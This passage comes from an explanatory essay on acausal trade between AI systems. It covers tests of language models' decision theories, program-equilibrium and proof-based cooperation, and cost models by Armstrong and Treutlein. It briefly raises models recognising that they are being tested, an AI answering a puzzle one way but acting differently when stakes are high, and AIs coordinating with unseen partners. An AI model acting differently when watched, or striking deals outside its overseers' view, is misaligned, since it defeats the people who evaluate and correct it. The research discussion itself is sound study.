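In one of those transcripts, an agent receives a letter asking for $100 million. Because a perfect predictor is involved, an agent that pays learns that there was no scandal, while an agent that refuses learns that there was one, which will cost $150 million. EDT recommends paying because paying is evidence that there was no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent the scandal, and Mythos 5 refused. Some critics think cases like this show that EDT is so clearly wrong that it deserves no credence, which would undermine the wager for EDT but not the version based on FDT.

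A preference for FDT doesn't explain every exception. Cooper, who worked on the dataset, examined 17 questions on which the earlier model Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, and judged that FDT and EDT give the same answer to 13 of them. Cooper had set aside another 16 answers because the questions also measured something else. One of those questions asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but it could just as easily reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

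### Choosing in a game

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had language models choose a move instead of asking for their opinions. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was, and collected ten answers for each setting. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

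Six of the nine models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero above that. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated because they expected higher payoffs from doing so. They expressed concern for their own payoffs throughout but mostly not for the players' joint welfare, and they made arguments like Hofstadter's more often as the score rose. Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and used it to calculate an expected value, much as an EDT agent would. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, and so defected.

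Some models also responded to similarity scores that were irrelevant to their choice. In a later test, the researchers told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence of how a player will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised the score as noise, but when it reached 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. Kundu and colleagues warn that a similarity score can work as "a persuasive label". An EDT agent should cooperate only if the score is evidence about the other player's choice, so these models were following a cruder rule than EDT.

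### From answers to behaviour

These results show that many current models can follow non-causal arguments, and that some act on them when points are at stake. They are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do with the resources of a galaxy. A model may favour one-boxing because it learned from text by people who favour it. This could also explain part of the link with capability, since stronger models learn more from that text. Anthropic says that some of Mythos 5's answers may be affected by its recognising that it is being tested. An AI could also give one answer to a puzzle but act differently when it had much to lose by following that answer.

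The games also don't test whether a model has the goals that acausal trade requires. Any points a player wins in a prisoner's dilemma go to that player, so even Tally would have a reason to cooperate with its copy if it followed EDT. No test described here shows whether a model would give up anything to influence events in a place it can never observe. The model is also told that another player exists and how similar that player is to it, while an acausal trader would have to work out both for itself.

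Further training could change how models reason. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high reward, might favour CDT, because many of its algorithms select for actions that cause high reward. Suppose a large group of copies of a model play one another at Hofstadter's stakes, and half of them cooperate. The cooperators average $1.50 and the defectors $3, so training that strengthens above-average behaviour will strengthen defection until every copy defects. After training of this kind, the language model Kimi K2.6 was more than three times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. Those games were far simpler than the training that companies normally use, which could have a much weaker effect.

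Designers might also build their systems not to trade acausally. To do that by choosing a system's decision theory, they would need to know how to implement the theory. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, treats how to implement a decision theory as a separate question from which theory is right.

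## How could agents without contact predict each other, and what would it cost?

An AI with suitable goals and a suitable decision theory still has to work out what its partner wants and will do. If the trade relies on reciprocity, the AI must also predict how the partner's behaviour depends on its own. The most thorough method is to run the partner's mind on the AI's own hardware, but this also takes the most computation, and its simplest form doesn't work.

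### Simulating the partner

The blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes two players in separate rooms who each have perfect copies of both players' brains. Each can hold the negotiation in its own room, knowing that the other's will reach the same conclusion. Neither has to trust the other, because each has already watched a copy of the other go through with the deal.

If each player's rule is to simulate the other and do whatever the other does, A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end. A faster computer wouldn't help. If each player's reasoning contained a complete run of the other's and at least one further step, each would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible.

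The loop disappears if only one of them simulates. If B knows that A will simulate B and copy its choice, B can see without simulating anything that it will get $3 by cooperating and $1 by defecting, at Hofstadter's stakes. Caspar Oesterheld describes a version of this in episode 49 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), where one player commits to a simulating program before the other chooses. A powerful agent could deal with a weaker one this way, as long as the weaker one can work out the stronger one's rule. But an exact simulation takes roughly as much computation as the partner uses to decide, so simulating an equal would be computationally demanding even without a loop.

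### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists study this kind of prediction in *program games*. Each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Several researchers came up with the idea independently from 1984 onwards. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

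The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get $3 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most $1 because the other player's program defects, so neither has a reason to switch. The only computation required is comparing two texts.

These programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. An extra space in one of them would have the same effect. Two civilisations that have never met have no realistic chance of writing the same program character for character.

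A program that checks its opponent's code less strictly can cooperate with more programs, but it is also easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs decided whether to cooperate by looking for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

Reading each other's code also doesn't determine which deal the players will reach. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. For example, A could cooperate 60% of the time while B always cooperates, giving A an average of $3.80 and B $1.80. B would accept this if A's program would otherwise always defect and leave B with $1.

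### Simulating with a chance of stopping

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, not how its opponent's code is written. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

If two players submit this program, A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies the choice of the one it simulated, so the first program cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place inside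 the simulation.

Against its own copy, each side needs 1/ε program runs on average, counting the first. A smaller ε therefore costs more computation, but it also gives less away to defectors:

| ε | Average runs against a copy | Defector's average winnings | The program's average winnings against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | $2.00 | $0.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $1.40 | $0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $1.04 | $0.99 |
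| 0.001 | 1,000 | $1.004 | $0.999 |

In every row, a defector gets less than the $3 it could have had by cooperating. At these stakes, an opponent could profit by defecting some of the time only if ε were above a third. The number of runs also varies a lot. With ε at 0.01, about one chain in twenty is longer than 300 runs.

Filan suggested to Oesterheld that all these runs were wasteful, and Oesterheld mostly agreed. He thought a program could often skip them by analysing the other program's code first. If A's program detects that B's follows the same rule, it can infer that the chain will end in cooperation and that every program above will copy that choice, so it can cooperate immediately. This avoids most of the runs, but only if A's program can recognise the rule in code that someone else wrote.

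The method runs into more serious trouble with three players. If each program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε at 0.01 that is 1.98, so the average number of runs nearly doubles at every level and reaches about 930 by the tenth. The process may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program first draw a random number that determines how deep its simulations will go. The program then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that each of them draws a smaller depth.

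If all the programs can consult the same source of random numbers, this method can support essentially any outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Agents without contact have no obvious source to share, and Cooper and colleagues prove that without one, simulation can't support all of those outcomes in every game. It still can in games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff. Trade between universes may be such a game, since Treutlein assumes in his model that each universe contributes separately to an agent's total payoff.

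Oesterheld's program also cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated whatever it did. Filan worries about this because the world contains many more objects than strategic agents, and an agent shouldn't give up anything for a rock that would have stayed put anyway. A distant civilisation might likewise produce what an AI values for reasons unrelated to trade. To avoid giving it something in return, the AI would have to simulate the civilisation twice, once with the civilisation expecting cooperation and once with it expecting defection, and the simulations would start to multiply again. Oesterheld isn't sure exploiting such a partner is safe, because someone might be simulating the AI to see how it treats unconditional cooperators.

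### Proving what the partner will do

A program can sometimes prove what another program will do without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that use formal logic to reason about each other. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. For any statement, if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The result is surprising because it seems that the FairBots should get stuck, each waiting for the other to cooperate first. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, without giving hints, and that all of them got it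 wrong at first, as he had.

If the statement that both FairBots cooperate were provable, each FairBot would find a proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this if-then claim. By Löb's theorem, the statement itself is therefore provable, so the FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

This argument assumes that the programs can search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In a 2019 journal article, Critch proved a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed number of characters. The two programs can have different limits, but both limits must be large enough, and each must rise with the length of the opponent's code. If the limits are too low for either FairBot to complete a proof, both defect.

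The same logic can also produce mutual defection. If each program searched for a proof that the other would defect, and defected when it found one, both would find the proof and defect. Whoever writes the programs therefore has to make them search for a proof of the better outcome.

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) explains it for a group of people. Call the group *trustworthy* if it will cooperate whenever it has verified that it will cooperate, where verifying something means proving it. The lemma assumes that the group provably follows the rule "if we verify that we are trustworthy, we all cooperate". The proof has six steps:

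1. If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy, since cooperation then follows whatever the group has verified.
2. So if the group can verify that everyone will cooperate, it can also verify that it is trustworthy.
3. By the assumed rule, if the group verifies that it is trustworthy, everyone cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if the group verifies that everyone will cooperate, everyone does. This is the definition of trustworthiness, so the group is trustworthy.
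5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof that the group is trustworthy, so the group can verify it.
6. By the assumed rule, everyone cooperates.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to three agents that each check the group's trustworthiness before cooperating. The lemma's proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an approach that first proves Löb's theorem. The method doesn't require a branching set of simulations that grows with the group.

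The lemma is short, but it may still be hard to use with a real partner. Its six steps assume that the group follows the rule, and somebody has to prove this about the actual agents. Such a proof may be hard to find even if it is short. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 7 × 10⁷³ texts of 50 characters, so a program that tried them all would never finish. Cooper and colleagues add that if the other program is something like a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do. Simulation doesn't have this problem, because an agent can run a program it doesn't understand.

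The two agents don't need to use the same method. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) considers a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Suppose its opponent is the program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent's move. If the proving program cooperates, the copying program will cooperate whether or not it copies, so the proof is easy to find and both programs cooperate.

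### Reasoning about everyone at once

Critch applied these results to distant civilisations in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He argues that two civilisations could reach an agreement with much less computation by writing out arguments about each other than by simulating each other, because an argument can refer to itself without going on forever. In the story he criticises, civilisation A simulates civilisation B, which is simulating A, until the two reach an agreement. A might make some beautiful paperclips for B, for example, and B might give some animals happy lives for A. Critch accepts that such civilisations could have something to offer each other.

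Critch also thinks it is inefficient to look for partners one at a time. If a thousand civilisations all traded with each other in pairs, each would have to model 999 others, which makes nearly a million models in total. He suggests that each should instead work out what distant civilisations as a whole would value and produce that, so that many partners would reward it at once.

Critch expects the result to look more like a set of shared norms than a market, and he compares the reasoning to moral philosophy. He suggests that respect for boundaries might be one widely shared norm. He uses "boundary" for anything that roughly separates what happens on one side from what happens on the other, such as skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Boundaries are easy to notice, so a civilisation that thinks of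 this norm can expect others to have thought of it too. Critch deliberately leaves out a full argument for this conclusion, and he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms.

Some readers of the post were unconvinced. One asked whether Critch meant that simulation would *never* be worth the computation. This reader expected both simulation and argument to have diminishing returns, so that a civilisation would use some of each. Simulation could also take less computation than full nesting would require, because A could simulate B but use a separate, simpler model in place of B's own simulation of A. An agent that follows CDT may also cooperate if it thinks it could be inside a simulation, an effect that arguments can't produce.

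Another reader defended a general model that needs little compute by comparing it to social science. People predict roughly what a country will do by thinking about its government, culture and economy, without simulating every citizen. A superintelligence could similarly build a coarse model of the whole population of civilisations and learn much of what it would have learned from detailed simulations. A third reader doubted that the full range of possible worlds has enough large-scale order for this, and thought that trade might generally require perfectly accurate simulations. The defender conceded that the best arguments for such order come from the physics of our own universe and might not apply elsewhere.

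If civilisations like ours usually lose control of the AI systems they build, most potential partners may be AIs whose goals nobody chose. Human moral philosophy would then be a poor guide to those goals.

### Without the source code

The results about program games assume that each program can read the other's source code. Critch calls this an extreme assumption for two humans but a trivial one for computer systems. It could be realistic for AI systems on the same planet. Oesterheld's example is a charity that uses an AI to decide how much to donate and publishes the AI's code. Countries are partly transparent in a similar way, because outsiders can read their constitutions and laws.

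An agent in another universe can't send anything to its partner. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) presents a logical tournament with a slightly weaker assumption, in which programs read a description of how their opponent behaves instead of its code. But the description has to be complete enough to determine the opponent's choice, and a distant partner can't send such a description either.

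An AI without access to another agent's code could try to reconstruct it. It could start from a theory of how civilisations arise, work out what sort of AI they might build, and write a program that such an AI could plausibly be running. It could then simulate that program or prove things about it. The results would be correct for that program, but useful only if a similar one existed.

The partner would have the same problem, which limits how much A can gain from modelling B well. Suppose A guesses B's program exactly, but B thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that a program like A's exists. Even if A would return a favour worth 100 units, that would add only 0.0001 units to B's expected gain. B's choice will therefore hardly depend on what A would do, so A can gain almost no influence over B by reciprocating.

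Filan sees the proofs as a stand-in for cases where agents have good beliefs about each other but no proof. He hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds there too, but doesn't know if it does. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) gives reasons for doubt. A weather forecaster can be very confident that her forecast is reliable while giving rain a 5% chance. In the same way, an agent can trust its beliefs about a partner without believing that the partner will cooperate, so the step from trust to cooperation fails when those beliefs are probabilistic. Cooperation through Löb's theorem can also fail if the agents' proof systems differ slightly in strength, even if each agent is confident that both systems are sound. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities, but the post doesn't give a general decision procedure based on it.

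### Searching through possible partners

Since an AI can only infer which partners exist, it also has to decide which of the possible ones are worth modelling.

An AI can't examine every possible agent's program individually. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and any program capable of running a civilisation's affairs would be vastly longer than 300 bits. If the AI divided its computation equally among all the possible programs, each would get far less than one step.

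Possible trading partners might also want incompatible things. One civilisation might reward an AI for leaving an apple in a particular place, while another might reward it for keeping that place empty. Critics compare this to an objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that Pascal considered only one god, when there could be any number of others who reward different behaviour.

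The usual reply is that an AI can estimate what kinds of agents exist and how common each kind is without examining every agent. A poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small city, because its accuracy depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the population. An AI could similarly simulate a sample of civilisations and count how many would reward a given favour and how many would punish it. Davidson suggests in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* that the AI might avoid running all the simulations itself by buying other people's results.

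The AI needs a larger sample when fewer civilisations care about the favour. Suppose 30% of civilisations want something and 20% want the opposite, equally strongly. A random sample of about 200 will show which side is larger about 98% of the time. If only three civilisations in a billion want the apple and two in a billion want the place empty, the AI needs a sample of about 20 billion to be equally sure. This supports Critch's advice to produce what many partners value, since the AI can estimate demand for widely valued goods from a much smaller sample.

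However, a poll works only if the sample comes from the right population, and an AI can't sample real distant civilisations. It has to generate simulated ones from its own theory of what exists. If the theory wrongly implies that most civilisations care about apples, most of the simulated ones will too, and a larger sample will only make the AI more confident in the mistake. Simulations therefore can't show whether the theory is true, but the AI can still learn a lot from them about what the theory implies. For example, running simulations may be the only way to find out which goals evolved species would end up with under a given theory of physics and evolution.

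The AI's estimates will probably be best for civilisations that resemble its own. It has detailed evidence about one planet's history and could work out how that history might have gone differently. It has less evidence about species that evolved elsewhere under the same physics, and much less about universes with other physical laws, though trade with those universes would offer the largest gains from specialisation.

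Statistical estimates also weaken the incentive to reciprocate. Suppose B helps agents like A because it estimates that 70% of them return favours. B has no model of A in particular, so if A alone keeps its resources, B's estimate stays at 70% and B still helps. A therefore has a reason to do its part only if its choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Detailed modelling could make B's help depend on A specifically, but might use more resources than the trade would yield.

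## When is a possible trade not worth making?

Even if two agents could gain by helping each other, working out what the other wants may use more resources than the trade would gain. Such a trade is possible but unprofitable. Its gross gain, before subtracting the resources used to model the partner, depends heavily on how likely the partner is to exist. In the simplest model, the gross gain falls by a larger proportion than that probability does.

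### Two agents in separate rooms

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a model in which each agent sits alone in a room. The agents never meet and can't be sure the others exist. Each acts only in its own room, where it can produce something another agent wants by giving up some of what it wants itself.

In the two-agent version, A and B each know that they themselves exist and think the other exists with probability *q*. An agent gives up little value when it starts helping, but steadily more as it helps further. If A has already provided *x* units of value to B, A gives up *x* times the next small amount it provides. A therefore gives up *x*²/2 units of its own value to provide *x* units in total. Armstrong also assumes that each agent can predict the other and that a fair deal benefits both equally.

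Suppose both agents increase their gifts from *x* by the same small amount. A loses *x* times that amount and receives the full amount if B exists, so it receives *q* times that amount on average. Both should therefore keep increasing their gifts until *x* reaches *q*. At that point each gives *q*, loses *q*²/2 and expects to receive *q*², for a gross gain of *q*²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists (*q*) | Each gives | Each pays | Each expects to receive | Gross gain |
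|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Armstrong calls this pattern a *double decrease*. If B is half as likely to exist, A is half as likely to receive anything. B has the same doubts about A, so it gives half as much if it does exist, and the gain falls to a quarter. Giving less is still the right response, because if both agents kept giving 1 unit when *q* was 0.1, each would lose 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1.

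The same reasoning applies to other doubts about the partner. B might exist but refuse to trade, or want something that A can't provide. Either possibility lowers the chance of a return, so *q* is best understood as the probability that a partner exists and does its part.

In Armstrong's formula, some trade is worthwhile at any probability *q* above zero, but only because an agent loses almost no utility by giving the first bit of help. If each unit of help instead took 0.1 more utility to give than in his model, each agent would give *q* − 0.1 and gain (*q* − 0.1)²/2. The gain would be 0.08 instead of 0.125 when *q* is 0.5, and no trade would be possible when *q* is 0.1 or less, even if modelling took no resources.

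The double decrease also depends on the agents already knowing that they exist. An agent following updateless decision theory might keep to the policy that looked best before either agent knew it existed. Suppose each agent exists with probability *q*, and each agent's goal counts whether or not that agent exists. A policy of giving *x* units then has an expected return of *qx* and an expected loss of *qx*²/2, because an agent that doesn't exist gives up nothing. The best policy is to give 1 unit whatever *q* is, and the expected gain is *q*/2, which falls only in proportion to *q*.

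Once an agent knows that it exists, it may expect to lose by keeping to this policy. At *q* = 0.1, it gives up 0.5 and expects 0.1 in return. Armstrong leaves such deals out of his main model and doubts that agents would accept them. It is unclear why an agent would agree to something that gives it nothing at the moment it agrees, or how agents that have never met would share the same starting probabilities. They would also have to avoid dealing with agents that couldn't logically exist.

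### How quickly the gains fall

The condition from Treutlein that weighs what partners give against what the agent's own kind gives up also covers cases with several kinds of partner. For an agent of kind *t*, it is

Σ p(*t′* | *t*) × *G*(*t′*) ≥ p(*t* | *t*) × *L*,

where the sum covers every other kind *t′*. The term p(*t′* | *t*) is the probability that an agent of kind *t* assigns to any given agent elsewhere being of kind *t′*. *G*(*t′*) is how much an agent of that kind adds to *t*'s goal by cooperating, and *L* is how much each agent of kind *t* gives up. The condition applies when there are a great many agents, so that what happens in an agent's own universe is a negligible part of the total.

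These probabilities include what the agent has learned from its own existence. An AI that wants forests has some evidence that forest-loving AIs are common, and an AI that wants staples has the same kind of evidence about staple-loving AIs. If each therefore expects most AIs elsewhere to share its values, both have less to gain from trade, and they have nothing to gain if each is certain that all of them do. Treutlein adds that being thought unlikely to exist hurts an agent in the same way as having little to offer.

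He works through an example with two kinds of agent that are equally common overall. The table gives the gains that follow from his formulas, as a percentage of what an agent would get without trade. The logarithmic column assumes that each agent has a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another agent is of the other kind | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
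|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability, as in Armstrong's model, but with logarithmic returns it falls much more slowly because the agents still do more for each other. At a probability of 10%, agents with square-root returns spend 1.2% of their resources on the other kind's goal, while agents with logarithmic returns spend 10%. Those resources also do more good under logarithmic returns, because the first small investment in a goal produces most of its value.

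The double decrease therefore holds only for agents whose willingness to help drops quickly as their partners become less likely. It may not hold for an AI, whose returns could have a different shape.

### Adding the modelling cost

Neither set of figures includes the resources needed to model a distant civilisation. Including them extends the models beyond what Armstrong and Treutlein did, and the numbers below are illustrative because nobody knows how much such modelling would require.

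Suppose each agent in Armstrong's model must give up a fixed amount *F* to do the modelling required for trade. The trade is then worthwhile only if the gross gain, *q*²/2, is greater than *F*, which means that *q* must be greater than √(2*F*). If *F* is 0.02, *q* must be greater than 0.2. At *q* = 0.3, an agent's gross gain is 0.045 and its net gain is 0.025. At *q* = 0.1, the gross gain is only 0.005, so an agent that did the modelling would end up 0.015 worse off.

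A modelling cost *F* of 0.02 is only 4% of the gross gain from a partner that certainly exists, yet it makes trade not worthwhile with any partner that has less than a one-in-five chance of existing. Halving that threshold requires cutting *F* to a quarter. For trade to be worthwhile with a partner that has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, *F* would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³.

In Treutlein's example, how much agents can spend on modelling before trade stops being worthwhile depends heavily on whether their returns are square-root or logarithmic. Suppose every agent must spend the same share of its resources on modelling, and each gives the other kind a probability of 10%. With square-root returns, the trade stops being worthwhile once modelling takes more than 1.2% of their resources. With logarithmic returns, they could spend up to 83% and still do better than agents that spent nothing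 and didn't trade, because an agent with a billion units gets so little from the last of them that losing most of them barely matters. Even at a probability of 1%, agents with logarithmic returns could spend up to 14%.

An agent can model a possible partner in stages. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the correct theory of the world rules out a suitable partner, and a 20% chance that it makes one 50% likely. Overall *q* is 0.1, so a full model costing 0.02 isn't worth building. But if a rough study costing 0.001 could settle which theory is correct, the AI should start with that. It would then build the full model only in the 20% case, where it would gain 0.125 − 0.02 = 0.105. Including the cost of the study, its average gain would be 0.2 × 0.105 − 0.001 = 0.02. This works only if the partner, should it exist, carries out a similar study and reaches the same conclusion.

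*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses more ordinary games, in which one player can pay for information about the other by simulating them. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would very likely defect, so Alice keeps her money in the bank.

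Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, which can't tell whether it is in a simulation. This makes possible a second equilibrium in which Bobble's AI defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, Alice makes $16,250 and Bobble makes $25,000.

If the AI never defected, Alice would learn nothing by simulating it, so she would save her $7,000 and trust it without checking. Bobble could then make more money by defecting. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if a player simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. Here, the AI defects 7% of the time, so a $7,000 simulation has a 7% chance of saving Alice $100,000, which is worth $7,000.

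If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would simulate the AI just as often, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if the simulation costs more than $20,000, there is no equilibrium in which Alice simulates the AI, and the two lose a deal worth $50,000 between them. At any positive cost, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects the AI to defect and declines the deal without running the simulation.

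Bobble makes more than Alice because she pays for all the modelling. In reciprocal acausal trade, both sides usually have to pay.

### When agents start dropping out

Agents could differ a lot in the resources they need to model each other. This makes trade more fragile than the average requirement would suggest, because every agent that drops out makes trade less attractive to the rest.

Suppose *q* is 0.4 in Armstrong's model and modelling costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. If every agent that exists takes part, the gross gain is 0.4²/2 = 0.08. The 20% of agents whose costs exceed 0.08 would lose by taking part, so they drop out.

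The chance that a partner exists and takes part is now 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The gross gain falls to about 0.051, so only the 51% of agents with costs below that stay in. By the same reasoning, participation falls to 21%, then 3.5%, then 0.1%, and on towards zero. These are steps in an argument and needn't happen in sequence. The agents can't watch each other leave, but each can work through the whole argument and never take part.

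Yet if the agents didn't know their own costs, they would all have reason to prefer full participation. Each would get a gross gain of 0.08, and the average cost is 0.05, so they would be 0.03 better off on average. Agents that choose a policy before learning their own costs, and then keep to it, would all take part, including the agent with the highest cost, 0.1, which would lose 0.02. An agent following EDT that already knew its cost was 0.1 would drop out, because it would lose by taking part even if everyone else did.

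Small differences in *q* can decide whether trade happens. At *q* = 0.45, the gross gain from full participation is just over 0.1, so even the agents with the highest costs stay in. At *q* = 0.44, it is about 0.097, and only 3% of agents drop out at first. But their departure leads others to drop out, and after seven steps participation is below 2%.

Participation would not collapse completely if some agents had no modelling cost. Suppose *q* is 0.4 again, and 30% of agents already have good models of their partners, built for some other purpose. The rest have costs spread between 0 and 0.1 as before. Participation then settles at about 38%, with a gross gain of about 0.012, roughly a seventh of the gain from full participation. Whether trade survives therefore depends less on the average modelling cost than on how many agents have almost none.

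### Would a superintelligence notice the cost?

A superintelligence would have far more resources for running simulations than any agent before it. If the resources needed to model a trading partner stay fixed while the AI's total resources grow, modelling should eventually take a trivial share of them.

Suppose A and B both become a million times richer, so that each can give a million times as much for the same proportional sacrifice. The gross gain rises from *q*²/2 to 500,000*q*². If modelling still costs 0.02, the threshold for *q* drops from 0.2 to 0.0002.

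This doesn't happen if the cost grows too. The next table compares three kinds of cost, chosen to give the same threshold at the start.

| Modelling cost | Threshold for *q* at first | Threshold when both are a million times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.004/*q*, so that rarer partners cost more | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 2% of the agent's resources | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The cost could be fixed if the AI only needed to learn a few general facts, such as which goals evolved species tend to have, because it could use the same facts to deal with any number of partners. The second row is more realistic if the AI has to search for partners, since rarer kinds take longer to find.

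The third row would apply if the AI had to simulate its partners exactly and they used more computation as they grew richer. But an AI may need very little of its computing power to decide whether to trade, even if its other decisions are extremely complicated. The share in the third row could then be far smaller than 2%.

An AI may also do some of the modelling for other reasons. For example, it might simulate the evolution of intelligent life to predict what it could encounter as it spreads through space. Only the extra work needed for trade counts towards *F*, and that could be a tiny part of the total.

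Modelling would be easiest for AIs with a common origin. If several factions on Earth couldn't agree on what to do with space, each might send probes in a different direction, carrying an AI that shared its values. The expansion of the universe would eventually leave the probes permanently unable to communicate. But each AI would still have detailed records of how the others were built and what they wanted, so it could be almost certain that they existed and would start with most of the model it needed. If one AI later found that its region suited another's goals better than its own, and expected the other to be in the reverse position, each could pursue the other's goals without any contact.

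This case is much easier than trade with an unknown civilisation in another universe, because *F* is low, *q* is close to 1, and the AIs' designers could have agreed beforehand on how to divide the gains.

### Waiting for cheaper computation

An AI that finds a trade unprofitable can postpone it instead of rejecting it. Delay does unusually little harm in acausal trade because the partner never sees when the AI does its part and only needs to predict that the AI eventually will.

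One argument for a very long delay comes from research on why humans have seen no sign of aliens. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations may have settled large parts of the universe and then gone dormant until it gets colder. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. Over about 1.4 trillion years, the radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 degrees above absolute zero to its final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above it. They estimate that a civilisation that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computation.

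If that were right, and both A and B waited, they could do 10³⁰ times as much computation. With a fixed modelling cost, this would lower the threshold for *q* by a factor of 10¹⁵, from 0.2 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Waiting would not lower the threshold if the cost were a fixed share of their resources.

But the thermodynamic argument for waiting is probably wrong, or at least doesn't apply yet. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a computer doesn't have to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. The universe is full of things out of equilibrium with each other, such as a hot object near a cold one. A civilisation can use such a difference to erase bits, and the number it can erase doesn't depend on the temperature of space.

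Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference in that matter. Their calculation treats the background radiation as an infinite heat sink, and they note that the real universe might behave differently in ways that undermine both sides' conclusions.

An AI might also wait because it could later find better algorithms for predicting other minds, or learn enough physics to rule out most of the universes it had been considering. To trade later, it would have to set aside enough resources for both the modelling and the trade. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to be patient, partly because few dangers could stop them from collecting a distant reward.

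Waiting can also destroy a trade. If an AI learns in the meantime that its partner has nothing to offer, it will do its part only if it follows an updateless policy. The partner may foresee this and offer less from the start.

### Can large numbers make up for low probabilities?

Armstrong concluded that most of the obstacles to acausal trade were practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems. Agents might be so unusual that nobody could guess they existed. Two agents might have conflicting goals, incompatible ways of making decisions, or different ideas of a fair deal. Some designers might deliberately build agents that refuse to trade.

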